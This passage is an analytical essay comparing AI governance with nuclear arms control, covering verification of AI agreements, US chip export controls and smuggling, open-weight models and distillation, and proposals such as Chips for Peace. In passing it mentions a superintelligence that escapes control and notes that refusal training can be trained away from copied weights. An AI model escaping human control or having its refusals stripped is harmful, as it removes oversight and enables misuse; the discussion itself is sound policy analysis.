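Baker makes a more ambitious case, concluding that, with enough preparation, checking compliance with an AI agreement need not be harder than nuclear tasks that governments have already managed. The claim covers only the training of models on large numbers of specialized chips. Baker leaves out algorithms and data, the other sources of progress in AI, because they are harder to track. The study came out in April 2023, a month before OpenAI's proposal, and Baker did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team.

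Baker takes the objections governments are likely to raise and looks for a nuclear case at least as difficult as each. Governments may not want to say where their data centers are, but nearly all of them disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and Washington and Moscow even told each other where they based their nuclear weapons. Governments may also object to letting outsiders near secret equipment, but they allowed inspectors and cameras close to sensitive centrifuges.

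They may also object to the cost of inspections. For a pessimistic estimate, Baker assumed 2.5 billion AI chips worldwide, far more than existed, and a violation that used between 10,000 and 100,000 of them for a year. Inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching it. By Baker's rough estimate, IAEA inspectors already examine about 140,000 items a year.

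The nuclear record is good but less conclusive than it sounds. No state is known to have tried to divert enough material for a bomb from a site under full safeguards. However, seven states pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the NPT, several of them at secret sites. Additional Protocols were supposed to fix this problem, but Baker calls them nearly untested, because hardly any state has pursued a weapon while under one. The protocols may deter cheating, or states that intend to cheat may not sign them.

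Baker's conclusion also depends on two large preparations. First, governments have to set up a modest inspection system early, so that they can expand it in an emergency. There are good precedents for starting small, since the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research and experimental reactors, and the superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. Second, someone has to invent a secure and affordable way to check what chips have done without exposing their owners' secrets. Nobody has done this yet, and if nobody does, the comparison with nuclear verification fails on its most important point.

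Most work since then has produced verification designs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods and ways to evade each. Some of the methods work remotely, and others need access or special hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher, 2024) works out verification approaches for three sample policies. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) find some approaches workable but expect severe political resistance to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons.

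A few components of a verification system exist. In 2023 Shavit and two colleagues tested, on small language models, a way to prove which data a model was trained on. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, had built optional software that can estimate which country a chip is in. However, locating chips is the easier part of checking compliance, and no two rival governments appear to have tried a full inspection of a working data center.

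### Is AI too easy to hide?

Afina and Lewis, writing for Chatham House in June 2023, thought the IAEA had been extraordinarily successful but advised against copying it for AI. They concluded that methods like the IAEA's would not work because bomb material is hard to produce and leaves traces, whereas AI is mostly software and spreads easily. Vadim Kozyulin, a specialist at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, agreed in October 2026, telling Lenta.ru that an AI version of the IAEA was unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control.

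Baker would answer that training a frontier model does have a physical bottleneck, the chips, and that only a few factories can make the best ones. This answer works for a model that does not exist yet, but not for an open-weight model already on thousands of computers, and it will get weaker if developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer chips. Inspectors could at best delay the spread of a given capability, which is roughly what they have done with nuclear weapons.

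Afina and Lewis also said there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. That claim is weaker now that the UN's own scientific panel has warned, in June 2026, that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", as UNRIC reports. The warning is a judgment about the future and doesn't demonstrate the risk, but a diplomat can no longer dismiss the concern as one that only companies and campaigners raise.

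They suggested other institutions as models: the US Food and Drug Administration for supervising the staged release of new products, and the IPCC for supplying evidence. The UN has since created a body similar to the IPCC. Both ideas are sensible, but neither institution does what an arms-control inspector does. A product regulator works because companies need its approval to sell, and it would have no such leverage over a government that trains a secret AI model for its own army.

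AI Frontiers has published a more hopeful argument that auditors with full access to AI companies could suffice. Without waiting for special chips, they could read code, logs and internal messages, and ask engineers what a recent large training run was for, so they might learn what they couldn't learn by counting chips. Within one country, where the law can compel a company to open its files, this is probably the quickest way to begin. It is much harder between rivals because auditors could use full access to spy, and Washington would be very unlikely to give Chinese auditors such access to OpenAI.

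Auditors who visited only known companies would also repeat the IAEA's mistake in Iraq. A record of all chips sold would help them, since they could then trace any large batch that appears in no company's books.

### When a state is caught

Wasil draws lessons about enforcement from Iran, relying partly on *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares five security agreements. Iranian dissidents exposed the country's secret enrichment program in 2002, and inspectors confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. The Security Council imposed sanctions, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on its program and intrusive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, although the IAEA had not found Iran in violation of it.

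Verification in Iran has become harder since Wasil wrote. After Israel attacked in June 2025, Iran barred inspectors from its enrichment sites, and the agency could no longer verify a stockpile that might be enough for up to ten weapons. Yamaguchi and Gambrell (2026) report in *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites* that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, expected access to resume under an interim agreement between Washington and Tehran. The day before, an Iranian spokesman had said no visits to the bombed sites were planned.

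Wasil's Syrian example concerns the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons rather than the IAEA. In 2021 the organization's members suspended some of Syria's privileges for violating the ban on chemical weapons, but Russia protected Syria from tougher measures in the Security Council. Similarly, when the IAEA's board reported Syria to the Council in 2011 over the destroyed reactor, the Council did nothing.

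This is a more serious problem for AI than for nuclear weapons, because the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have Security Council vetoes. The IAEA mostly inspects states that have promised not to have nuclear weapons, and the NPT does not require the nuclear powers to open their arsenals to it. An AI inspectorate would have to start with the leading powers. The better precedent may therefore be the missile treaties, under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other and either could withdraw if it caught the other cheating.

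Wasil accepts that countries will not always comply and that great powers may leave, but thinks an agreement could still be worthwhile without lasting forever. If it held for 10, 30 or 50 years, researchers could use the time to learn how to control advanced AI. That is a reasonable standard, and arms control agreements have sometimes met it.

Speed is a harder problem. Thirteen years passed between the exposure of Iran's program and the deal that limited it, and the world could tolerate the delay because enriching uranium is slow. A prohibited training run might take weeks, and someone could copy the resulting model in an afternoon. Parties to an AI agreement would have to settle the consequences of violations in advance, such as an automatic halt to chip deliveries, rather than negotiate them after each one.

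### What inspectors can do with the comparison

Participants in the February roundtable doubted that a body like the IAEA would fit AI, and a working inspector might well agree. But the comparison can be useful even to someone who rejects the institution, because it breaks a vague demand for oversight into questions that inspectors routinely answer: what an owner has to declare, what someone can count, how a cheat would evade the count, and how soon anyone would notice. An inspector who thinks the idea fails can say at which step, and a skilled engineer may be able to address the problem. Comparisons with Hiroshima or the Manhattan Project give an inspector much less to work on.

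Inspectors also have experience with the hardest part, checking something secret without seeing it. Under New START, they counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid the design. Under earlier agreements, teams of 30 lived beside missile factories and examined what came out of the gates without going inside. From 2007, Britain and Norway developed a radiation detector that analyzed a warhead's plutonium but displayed only a red or green light. AI inspectors need a similar device that shows only whether a training run stayed within agreed limits.

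Some specialists are already working on such problems, including Fujimoto and Benz at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. They chose the nuclear comparison partly because it offers the longest record of hostile superpowers building checks that both could trust. They think arms control is not ready for AI and want AI researchers to take the lead in preparing it. Their interest doesn't show that the comparison convinced them AI is dangerous, since an inspector can design a good inventory of chips without believing in superintelligence. An inspector's belief in the danger hardly matters to someone seeking practical help, but it does matter to someone who wants the inspector to support a treaty.

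## Chip export controls: treating computing power like uranium

Governments can refuse to sell the same chips that AI inspectors would count. The United States has restricted exports of its best AI chips to China since 2022, before anyone had worked out how to inspect a data center. Some supporters of the policy compare chips to fissile material, reasoning that a government can limit who builds a dangerous technology by controlling a scarce ingredient.

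### What a chip has in common with enriched uranium

Many countries have uranium, but few could turn it into a bomb. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope needed for weapons, and raising that share takes thousands of centrifuges. AI chips also start from a common material, silicon, and the hard part is manufacturing them. TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, using machines that only ASML of the Netherlands can build. Nvidia, an American company, dominates AI chip design. An export official can therefore think of chips as enriched uranium and ASML's machines as centrifuges.

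After India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, the main nuclear exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on what they would sell and on what conditions. China joined the group in 2004. Chip controls, by contrast, are aimed at China, which has far more money, engineers and factories for getting around an embargo than Iraq or Libya ever had.

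AI chips also become outdated within a few years, whereas uranium-235 enriched in 1950 would still work in a bomb today. A country that cannot buy new chips therefore falls further behind for as long as suppliers keep improving them. But chips can be reused, unlike the uranium in a bomb, and a chip that has finished training one model can start on another the same day.

### Four years of changing rules

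In October 2022, the Commerce Department imposed its first broad controls on AI chips, covering any chip above certain performance limits. It tightened them a year later. Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, that stayed within the limits. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the department required a license for the H20 too in April 2025, then lifted the restriction in July, after which Beijing restricted imports of the chip. China presumably wanted to protect its own chipmakers, whereas a state seeking a bomb would be very unlikely to turn away enriched uranium.

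In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chip exports. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule but did not formally withdraw it for another 18 months. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centers used by Chinese AI companies, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

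In January 2026 the department loosened its policy on the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip though not the newest. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) said officials would consider applications to sell it to China case by case instead of refusing them by default. The government would take 25% of each sale. Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reported that by 11 May officials had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested. The approved chips included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military. Nvidia says it made only limited shipments and has now stopped them.

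Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a score that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, its leading chip of 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion, but exempts American companies operating there.

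The rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and the two governments still disagreed over chips after the meeting (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A day later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place."

US controls on chips look more like the Cold War controls on computers and machine tools than like controls on bomb material. The government weighs sales to military-linked companies case by case and takes a share of the price, which it would not do with bomb material. The Cold War controls also tightened and loosened with relations between the superpowers.

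### What got through

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated how much computing power smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. It made one estimate from indictments and press reports about chips leaving legitimate supply chains, and another from evidence about dealers inside China. The combined median is equivalent to 660,000 H100 chips, about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The estimates range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, which Epoch AI assumed was between 10% and 80%.

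The cases in its database range from a college student with six chips to an alleged scheme worth $2.5 billion. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with helping send billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China through a Southeast Asian company, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026). Trade statistics also point to smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia for 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

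Disagreement inside the administration has hindered enforcement. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports, citing sources, that Trump approved curbs on Nvidia's sales three times while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stalled. Bessent said four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for possibly diverting Nvidia chips to China, but the Commerce Department had not done it. Megaspeed says it complies with the law. Trump told reporters that one view "wants to be friendly with China" and the other wants a blowup, and that both were acceptable. American officials have disagreed about nuclear exports too, but a president would find it hard to describe support for selling enriched uranium to a rival as an acceptable view.

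### "Like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea"

In an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos five days after the January rule appeared, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the H200 sales crazy and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," as Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reported. He repeated the comparison in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he also argued more narrowly that China is several years behind in mass-producing advanced chips and that the United States has no reason to help it through the critical period.

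Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the comparison "lunacy" and said China already had plenty of computing power, according to NDTV's *Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's 'Nukes To North Korea' AI Chip Analogy*. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he objected that a chip is not enriched uranium and that China can eventually make its own chips. Tom's Hardware reported that he also told a Stanford class that comparing Nvidia's processors to atomic bombs made no sense and that export controls had backfired.

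A defense official who accepted Amodei's comparison would support a complete ban, stiff prison sentences for smugglers and pressure on allies to join in. Neither a fee nor a promise that the buyer was a civilian company would make a sale acceptable. An official who took the comparison literally might even consider sabotaging Chinese data centers. An official who agreed with Huang would treat chips as commercial hardware, license most sales and try to keep Chinese developers dependent on American products.

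Amodei and Huang both overstated their cases. A chip is an ingredient rather than a finished weapon, so a closer parallel would be selling centrifuge parts to a country with a weak enrichment industry. North Korea is also an odd choice, because it has had nuclear weapons since 2006, while the usual worry about China is that it will catch up. Amodei's narrower argument about timing is better, and a listener can accept it without believing that a data center is like a bomb. If China already had all the computing power it needed, as Huang claimed, suppliers would hardly have sought licenses to send its companies millions more chips. Both men also had money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that want them.

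Huang made a fairer point in June, when he said officials should be very specific about the risk before writing export controls, according to Fortune (2026). A military planner can't tell from the North Korean comparison whether to expect better Chinese missiles, more cyberattacks or a superintelligence that escapes control, and each would call for a different policy.

Amodei's remark had no visible effect on the administration, which kept approving H200 sales for months. Its policy hardened in November, after Huang resigned over reports of an affair with a woman who had worked at Megaspeed. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that Huang had been a key driver of the argument for selling chips to China and that the revelations had put that argument into question. Officials seem to have changed their minds even though the merits of the argument had not changed. The scandal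 was a reason to investigate Nvidia's compliance, but it had no bearing on whether Chinese companies would do more harm with American chips than without them.

### Three objections from Horowitz and Kahn

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn make the most developed case against the uranium comparison in a June 2025 AI Frontiers essay, where they call nonproliferation the wrong framework for AI. Both have worked on defense policy at the Pentagon, so they belong to the audience the comparison is meant to persuade.

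They argue first that AI is far more general than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and the most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is the bomb. AI has uses in almost every business and government office, and many good models are free to download. AI may make some weapons easier to build, but so does having more people with physics doctorates, and nobody restricts doctorates the way they restrict weapons.

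Second, an export cartel works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them, and AI has no input that suppliers can reliably withhold. Chips come closest, but people smuggle them, Chinese companies have strong incentives to learn to make them, and better algorithms let developers use fewer of them.

Their third objection is that AI's strategic value grows with its quality and quantity, like that of aircraft or electricity, whereas even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might be an exception, but they consider it an unproven idea.

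Chips have many uses, which is a good reason not to restrict all of them, and the November rule partly reflects this by exempting the systems that online retailers and social media companies use. Having many uses is a weaker reason to leave the best chips uncontrolled, because governments already restrict jet engines and other goods with large civilian markets.

Defenders of the controls can best answer the point about inputs with production figures, which suggest that computing power can be controlled for several years, even if not forever. The Hudson Institute argues that frontier AI increasingly benefits from scale, which China cannot yet supply. It cites estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce only 1–2% as much advanced computing power as the United States in 2026. Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory,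 the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor, and American controls limit both the quality and the number of chips it can make. By Epoch AI's count, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including what China makes itself.

Horowitz and Kahn's third objection helps the defenders. Nuclear controls fail badly if even 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium gets through, because a single bomb matters so much. If the value of AI grows by degrees, a partial shortage of chips still does some good. When smugglers bring in 660,000 chips but a country's companies wanted several million, the country has fewer chips for training models, doing experiments and running copies of existing models. Chip controls can therefore be worth having even if they leak at a rate that would be disastrous in nuclear nonproliferation.

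How long chip export controls remain useful depends on how soon the target country can replace the chips it is denied. In *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* quotes experts who predict that American pressure will speed China's move to domestic chips. These experts have an interest in saying so, but there is a precedent. In the mid-1960s, the US government held up sales of advanced computers to France's atomic energy commission, which wanted them for hydrogen bomb work. Partly in response, France launched a state program in 1966 to build its own computer industry. France tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968, although its computer industry never caught up with America's.

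### An ingredient that developers need less of each year

The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as a "significant quantity", meaning that it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb from that much. Better designs can reduce the amount needed, but only down to a physical minimum, so the agency can use the same figure for decades.

A comparable figure for AI starts from a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size that American rules have used to mark out the most powerful models. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as an H100 can, then in 100 days it performs

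4 × 10¹⁴ × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ operations.

Dividing 10²⁶ by that gives about 29,000 chips. But algorithms improve, so developers can later reach the same capability with fewer operations. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, the same capability needs about 4,800 chips after one year and 800 after two.

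| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips needed for the same capability | 29,000 | 4,800 | 800 |
| Training runs that 660,000 smuggled chips could power at once | 23 | 137 | 820 |
| A "significant quantity" of uranium-235, if it shrank as fast | 25 kg | 4.2 kg | 0.7 kg |

The middle row is calculated as if one owner held all the smuggled chips, but they are scattered among many. The efficiency estimate is an average that may not last, and some of the gains may be available only to developers with large computers and very good engineers. Still, if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb had fallen like this, nuclear safeguards would have collapsed within a few years.

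A data center with 760 H100s would need more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so the November rule's limit seems needlessly strict today. But if training efficiency improves sixfold a year, in two years the same chips could match the capability of such a run in about 106 days.

The size of a training run is already a poor guide to which models matter. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A control that applied only above 10²⁶ would have missed them. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company runs many experiments before the final training run and needs chips to serve its customers afterward, so the total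 number of chips it owns matters more than the number it needs for one model.

Efficiency gains also help whoever has the most chips. An algorithm that lets China do six times as much with its chips lets American companies do the same with theirs. Controls can therefore preserve an American lead even though they cannot keep China from gaining any particular capability for long. That is enough for an official concerned with the military balance. It is much less useful to someone worried about terrorists, because a model that can help make a biological weapon doesn't become safer when a better model exists elsewhere.

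### Weights that anyone can copy

A trained model's parameters, or weights, are stored as a file. At one byte each, a trillion parameters take up a terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in a little over two hours. Unlike a country that gives away enriched uranium, a person who shares the file still has it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model or steals a closed one gets the finished product, and needs far fewer chips to run it than its developer needed to train it.

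These copies are not far behind the best models. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January. Another analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found that at an earlier date the gap was four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions, perhaps because developers train their models to do well on the public ones. The true gap may therefore be wider than Raschka's figure, but even ten months is a short time to prepare hospitals, power companies or armies for what a new model can do.

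Developers can also imitate a model without stealing its weights through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. In July 2026 the White House's top science official accused Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi, of distilling Anthropic's technology, probably using Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026). If the accusation is right, Moonshot benefited from computation run on Anthropic's chips, with no export license involved. The comparison with nuclear technology fails here, because buying electricity from a nuclear plant doesn't teach a customer how to build a reactor.

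Washington did plan to control some weights directly. The AI Diffusion Rule created an export category for the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted published weights. The November rule abolished the category. The government can still act quickly while the weights are on one company's computers, as it did with its June order against Anthropic's models. Once a company has published them, the government can withhold only the chips needed to run them, and ordinary commercial hardware may be enough for the smaller models.

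### How much time the controls buy

Horowitz and Kahn concede that export controls give a country "a window of time" before competitors catch up. The sixfold estimate allows a rough guess at how long. If controls cut a rival's supply of chips by a factor of *k*, and the rival gets the same algorithms at the same time, it reaches a given capability later by

ln *k* / ln 6 years.

Halving the supply of computing power causes a delay of less than five months, and cutting it to a tenth causes a delay of about 15. The United States has acquired roughly seven times as much computing power as China since 2022, which would suggest a lead of about 13 months.

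Raschka measured a much shorter lead. Smuggled and rented chips may account for part of the difference, and distillation for more. American companies also divide their chips among several competing laboratories and use many of them to serve customers. The calculation is crude, but it suggests that closing gaps in enforcement could matter more than adding to the list of banned chips. The calculation also leaves out how many copies of a model a country can run. A Chinese model as good as an American one is less useful to an army or a research laboratory that can run only a seventh as many copies.

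Nuclear nonproliferation has also mostly bought time, and governments sometimes used it well. Brazil and Argentina ran secretive nuclear programs in the 1970s and 1980s, and import restrictions slowed the work. The delay left time for civilian governments to replace the generals in both countries, and for the two countries to agree in 1991 to inspect each other.

For someone worried about loss of control, the extra time that export controls provide is useful only if the leading developers spend it on safety. Controls on China don't slow the American companies that own most of the chips and are likely to build the most dangerous systems first. A larger lead could let those companies pause for testing without falling behind, or let them race one another with less foreign competition. Building an inspectorate could also take longer than the controls last. The IAEA, for example, was founded three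 and a half years after Eisenhower proposed it.

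## Atoms for Peace and Chips for Peace: what others get for holding back

A country that cannot buy advanced chips under the American rules gets nothing in return. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who once worked at OpenAI, proposed pairing such restrictions with a reward. The title comes from Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. The idea suits diplomats better than most nuclear comparisons because it begins with what each state would gain.

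### Three promises

Members of Chips for Peace would promise to regulate frontier AI at home, under common standards limited to catastrophic risks. Developers would test new models for dangerous abilities before release, and models without such abilities would stay outside the agreement. Governments would find the developers by monitoring the companies that supply the most computing power.

The states that gain most from AI would also promise to share the benefits, especially with poorer members. O'Keefe suggests these could include subsidized use of frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, training and cash. Recipients would help write the terms from the start, partly because many people in poorer countries think the IAEA's aid programs have fallen short.

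Finally, members would keep chips, large amounts of cloud computing and the riskiest models away from countries that stayed out. O'Keefe argues that they could do this because the United States and its allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose its own supply.

Each promise makes the others easier to keep. The benefits give states a reason to accept regulation, and the supply restrictions prevent states outside the scheme from attracting developers with looser rules. O'Keefe acknowledges that governments may be lenient with their own leading companies or build frontier systems themselves, and that someone has to pay for the benefits. He leaves open whether China could join, but thinks it would seriously weaken the scheme if it stayed out and learned to make its own advanced chips.

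*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) describes a similar arrangement, which it calls NPT+. A few powers would have the most advanced AI and agree on norms for using it. They would stop it from spreading further and compensate everyone else, perhaps with remote access to the models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) includes a nonproliferation treaty as one of four institutions for governing frontier AI.

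Emery-Xu and colleagues call NPT+ the only multilateral option with a strong precedent for a powerful military technology, but they do not particularly favor it and say it is too early to know whether it would work best for AI. Its main attraction is that great powers might accept it, because it protects their lead and mostly requires them to track goods crossing borders rather than admit inspectors to their own laboratories. Cheating also matters less, because a tenth nuclear state changes the balance of power far less than the first one did.

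Other states would dislike those same advantages. Emery-Xu and colleagues think there is probably no way to avoid dividing the world into countries with the technology and countries without it. They also expect the rules to weaken over time, as excluded states protest and companies in the leading states look for new customers.

### What Moscow saw in the Baruch Plan

The first attempt to trade restraint for access was much more ambitious. In March 1946, a group of advisers that included Oppenheimer wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal Report for the State Department, proposing that a UN authority own the world's uranium, run every dangerous plant and supply material for peaceful reactors. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no one country would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed.

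Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, changed it in ways that made it harder for Moscow to accept. He wanted to remove the Security Council veto in atomic matters and punish violators swiftly. His plan would also have begun with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States kept its bombs until the end of the process. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes this sequence as a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have taken the information and lost little by walking away.

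Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, made the same criticism at the time. He said the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages: the Americans did not know how far its atomic research had progressed or how much uranium it had. The plan asked Moscow to disclose this information before Washington decided whether to continue negotiating.

The Soviet counterproposal was just as one-sided. It would have banned atomic weapons and required the destruction of all existing ones, which were all American, within three months of the agreement taking effect, while the Soviet Union kept its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a refusal.

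Zaidi and Dafoe think fairer terms would also have failed. After August 1945 Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb and opposed to foreign inspectors. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, so they saw little reason to trade it away. By mid-1946 the administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda. Andrei Gromyko, who presented the Soviet proposal, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

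The plan's unfairness was therefore one of several reasons it failed, but it is the one that people drafting an AI agreement can do most about. They can test a draft against Wallace's objection by asking who gives something up first and what the other side could do after receiving it. A version of Chips for Peace that required China to disclose its data centers before it received any chips would fail this test. China also has more to bargain with than the Soviet Union had in 1946, since it already makes advanced models and gives many of them away.

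### Atoms for Peace and the Indian test

In 1953 Eisenhower proposed a plan that required much less of Moscow. The nuclear powers would contribute some of their uranium to an international agency, which would distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity. The agency ended up distributing little of it, because suppliers preferred to deal with customers directly. Over the next two decades the United States and other suppliers provided dozens of countries with research reactors, fuel and training.

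Canada agreed in the mid-1950s to give India a research reactor called CIRUS, and the United States supplied its heavy water. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but no international inspectors checked. Like any reactor that runs on natural uranium, CIRUS turned part of its fuel into plutonium, and India built a plant to extract it. In May 1974 India used that plutonium in its first nuclear test.

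The Indian government called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and said it had kept its word. This claim was less absurd than it sounds today, because the United States had spent years studying whether nuclear explosions could dig canals and release natural gas, and the NPT provides for its members to share in the benefits of peaceful explosions. But a device that can dig a canal can also destroy a city, so India's promise of peaceful use had not limited what it could build.

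Most countries that received help under Atoms for Peace never built a bomb, and the program led to the IAEA and its safeguards. India could also have obtained plutonium another way, though probably later. A negotiator can fairly conclude that peaceful access is a workable offer, provided the supplier asks what a recipient could do with each item if the recipient later abandoned peaceful use.

The supplier can also change its mind. The United States agreed in 1963 to fuel India's Tarapur power station for decades, but in 1978 Congress required most customers for American nuclear fuel to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. India refused, the American shipments stopped, and France took over the supply in 1982. Indian diplomats have reason to remember the cutoff, and it makes them wary of depending on a foreign supplier of AI.

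### Reactor fuel and software

Nuclear technology and AI are both dual use, meaning they have civilian and military uses. But turning civilian nuclear material into a weapon takes work that inspectors can detect, while using a civilian AI model for harm may take no extra work at all.

Most power reactors run on uranium in which 3–5% of the atoms are uranium-235, but bomb designers want about 90%. Nobody can make a nuclear explosive from fresh reactor fuel, however much they have, without first putting it back through centrifuges to enrich it further.

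This barrier is lower than the percentages suggest. About seven in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235. Ignoring losses, a plant that makes 4% fuel removes about 825 of the other atoms, leaving seven uranium-235 atoms in 175. To reach 90%, it has to remove only about 167 more. By the standard formula for enrichment effort, reaching 4% takes roughly three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90%. A plant that needed a year to make a bomb's worth of material from natural uranium would need about three months if it started with about 750 kilograms of reactor fuel.

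A country needs an enrichment plant to enrich reactor fuel to weapons grade, and most countries with power reactors have none. Even with a plant, the extra enrichment takes time and leaves traces that safeguards can detect. The other route to a bomb is the plutonium in used fuel. Used fuel is so radioactive that workers have to extract the plutonium by remote control behind thick shielding, in a plant whose purpose is hard to disguise. Suppliers can therefore sell fuel and reactors while withholding enrichment and plutonium extraction.

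An AI model has no such intermediate stage. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software for the bank to fix can also find them for a thief, using the same files, chips and electricity. Only the instructions differ. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company in North Carolina, set their AI methods to look for toxic molecules and had 40,000 candidates within hours. The list included the nerve agent VX and many molecules that the software predicted would be far deadlier. The software normally avoided toxic molecules, and the researchers had only reversed that criterion. They made none of the molecules, so they had no weapon, but no inspector outside the company could have seen the change.

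The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed to get around dual use by "denaturing" nuclear fuel, so that countries could run reactors on it but not make bombs from it. Zaidi and Dafoe note that this is not technically possible, although people believed it was in 1946. *Early International Nuclear Controls* (Sokolski 2025) examines how the early planners' fears shaped their ideas about which materials were safe, and how sound those fears were. The same question about safety applies to AI models trained to refuse dangerous requests. A model that refuses to help with a nerve agent still has the relevant knowledge, and anyone with a copy can train the refusal away.

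Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024) suggests that nuclear-style governance may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that someone can monitor. A frontier model in its developer's data center may meet those conditions, but a copy on someone else's computers is much cheaper to acquire and harder to monitor. AI Frontiers adds that companies earn money by making their models widely available, which gives them a commercial reason to weaken the restrictions.

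### What can a supplier safely share?

Suppliers can still promise peaceful access to a dual-use technology, but dual use limits what they can safely hand over. Emery-Xu and colleagues ask but do not answer whether countries can enjoy AI's benefits without receiving the technology itself or the riskiest inputs. O'Keefe's examples show that the answer depends on the kind of benefit.

| What a member receives | Nearest nuclear parallel | What it keeps if it leaves |
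|---|---|---|
| Use of a model on the supplier's computers | Electricity from a neighbor's reactor | The answers it has already received |
| Training and help adapting models | Training for nuclear engineers | The skills |
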